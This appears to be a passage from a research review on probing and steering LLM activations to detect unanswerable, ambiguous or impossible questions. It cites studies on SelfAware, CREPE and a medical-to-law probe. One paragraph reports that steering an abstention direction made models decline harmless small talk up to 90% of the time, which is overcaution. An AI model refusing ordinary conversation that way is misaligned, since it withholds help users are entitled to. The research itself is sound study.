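Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a signal that worked across four reading-comprehension datasets. They averaged a model's activations on unanswerable questions, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and used the difference as a direction. The further a question's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable. When they applied a direction to a new dataset, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by about 7% on average, compared with 30% for a trained classifier. Resetting the detection threshold with examples from the new dataset recovered most of the loss. The same directions worked moderately well on SelfAware and less well on CREPE, a collection of forum questions with false premises.

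Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations and see what the model does, a method known as steering. When Lavi and colleagues added v strongly, the two models they tested abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.2, so the models could barely tell the two apart. The arithmetic helps explain why. If v has length 1, adding α times v changes a question's score from h·v to

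(h + αv)·v = h·v + α

Steering of this kind raises every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. It shows that the direction affects whether a model abstains, but it changes only how readily the model abstains, not how well it distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took a direction built from several kinds of unanswerable question and tested it on small talk, where there is nothing to abstain from. Strengthening the direction raised the share of conversational openers that models declined to engage with from 8–14% to 64–90%. One model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction seems to include a general tendency to withhold a reply, so its effect on several kinds of question is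 weak evidence that the model detects the same gap in each.

The shared part looks smaller when the questions are carefully matched. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" fixes it. Other pairs replaced a real novel with an invented one, whose author the model could not know. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about ±0.02, so the overlap is real but slight. Weakening the ambiguity direction still made the model less likely to abstain on questions about invented things.

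### Impossible sums that get an answer

A model asked for cot(−540°), which is undefined, may reply "0". Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, investigated whether such models fail to recognise the problem or recognise it and answer anyway. They paired possible and impossible prompts in mathematics and programming. Before the models began to answer, a single direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

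They then compared this direction with one that separates the impossible prompts a model objects to from those it simply answers. The average cosine similarity was 0.40. The overlap with the direction for refusing harmful requests was much smaller, at 0.09. Du and Hu conclude that models have the signal but don't reliably use it to abstain, which would explain why a model can detect an impossible prompt and still answer it. The 0.40 may be too low, because the direction separating objections from answers was estimated from only about 50 responses per setting, and noisy estimates make directions look less alike. By their published counts, the models did point out a problem in 184 of 386 responses across the eight settings.

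Steering experiments give some support to their account. In 10 of 16 tests on mathematics and code, adding or subtracting the direction changed the model's behaviour by at least 30 percentage points more than a random direction did. On questions about passages, adding it had a weaker effect, of 4 to 24 points, and the models abstained too rarely without steering to test the effect of subtracting it.

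Du and Hu argue against treating their direction as a general marker of unanswerability. No added information would give cot(−540°) a value, because it is undefined. When they applied the direction to word problems that lacked information, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 depending on the model. The high scores may partly reflect prompt length, which alone separates the answerable and unanswerable questions in that test almost perfectly. On a subset where length did not help, their method scored 0.80.

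### Too hard, or impossible to answer?

Training with Shi and colleagues' reward can lead a model to confuse questions that are too hard for it with questions that have no answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether models represent these two kinds of question differently. He sorted SelfAware questions into answerable ones that a model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. For each question, he recorded the model's confidence in the words of its answer and a probe's score for answerability. The table gives the averages for Gemma 2 2B on a standardised scale.

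| Question | Confidence in the answer | Probe reading of answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence dropped both when the model answered wrongly and when the question had no answer, so it could not distinguish hard questions from unanswerable ones, whereas the probe could. Four other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern. The pattern also held when Wagner trained the probe without any of the wrongly answered questions, so he had not simply taught it to group them with the other answerable questions.

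Much of the near-perfect performance on SelfAware may still come from wording, since word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 on the same questions. CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from one forum. On CREPE, word counts gave an AUROC of 0.59, probes trained on CREPE reached 0.69 to 0.73, and probes trained on SelfAware and then frozen reached 0.65 to 0.70. Some signal seems to carry over from questions nobody can answer to questions with false premises, but it is much weaker than the SelfAware scores suggest.

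Wagner also used the probe's signal to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions. The model never challenged a false premise unprompted. When given the instruction for every question, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions, a d′ of about 0.5. When given it only for questions the probe had flagged, it challenged 42% and 14%, a d′ of about 0.9. Wagner writes that this roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, but by the usual definition precision rose from 56% to 75%, since the test had equal numbers of false and sound questions. The improvement came from better discrimination. Unlike Kamiński and colleagues' single-question probes, Wagner's had the advantage of learning from other questions in the same collection.

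### A medical probe applied to law

One probe has transferred from medicine to law, though it detects factual errors rather than unanswerable questions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, trained it on a model's reasoning about 1,173 medical exam questions. After each reasoning step, the probe estimates from how the activations change between layers whether the step contains a factual error. If it detects one, the system looks up relevant information and the model rewrites the step. On new medical questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.74 for one model and 0.75 for another.

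They then applied the probe unchanged to 1,101 multiple-choice law questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 28.5% correctly by itself and 42.2% with the probe, which triggered an average of 2.4 searches per question. When the model searched after every step, it averaged 4.5 searches and answered 40.0% correctly. This suggests the probe found useful moments to search, but Zhao and colleagues report neither its AUROC on law nor a comparison with the same number of searches at random moments. Much of the gain could come from the information itself, which GPT-5.1 had prepared for each test.

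Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect missing knowledge but not missing case facts. In the Colorado pay-cut case, a model might lack the rule that the worker has to object before quitting, and looking up the state's guidance would supply it. The model would then need to detect that the file doesn't mention an objection. No legal database records whether the worker objected, so someone has to ask the worker.

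### What a shared signal could explain

If a probe trained only on payphone-style problems also picked out patient records and benefit claims that lacked necessary information, that would help explain how ten updates on one arithmetic problem could change a model's behaviour in other subjects. The training would only need to connect an existing signal to abstention. Li and Gu believe that detection was already present in Qwen3-4B. But finding a signal that predates the training would not show that practice in arithmetic had improved judgment in medicine.

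A probe's failure would not rule out transfer either. Even if a model represents a missing price and a missing blood test quite differently, training might still connect both to the same habit of checking before answering.

The signal might also track how much information is missing rather than whether the question can be answered. In the stroke-score example, a record with four blanks was sufficient and one with a single blank wasn't, so a signal that grew with the number of missing items would rank them in the wrong order. Researchers could check for this by applying a frozen arithmetic probe to the records in ClinDet-Bench and comparing it with a simple count of the blanks, which would serve as a baseline, as word counts do for SelfAware.

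Testing for graded sufficiency would require cases like the blood-clot ones, where only the stakes change. If a probe tracks whether the information is sufficient for the decision, its output should change with the stakes. The probes trained so far could not have learned this, because every question in their training data had a fixed label.
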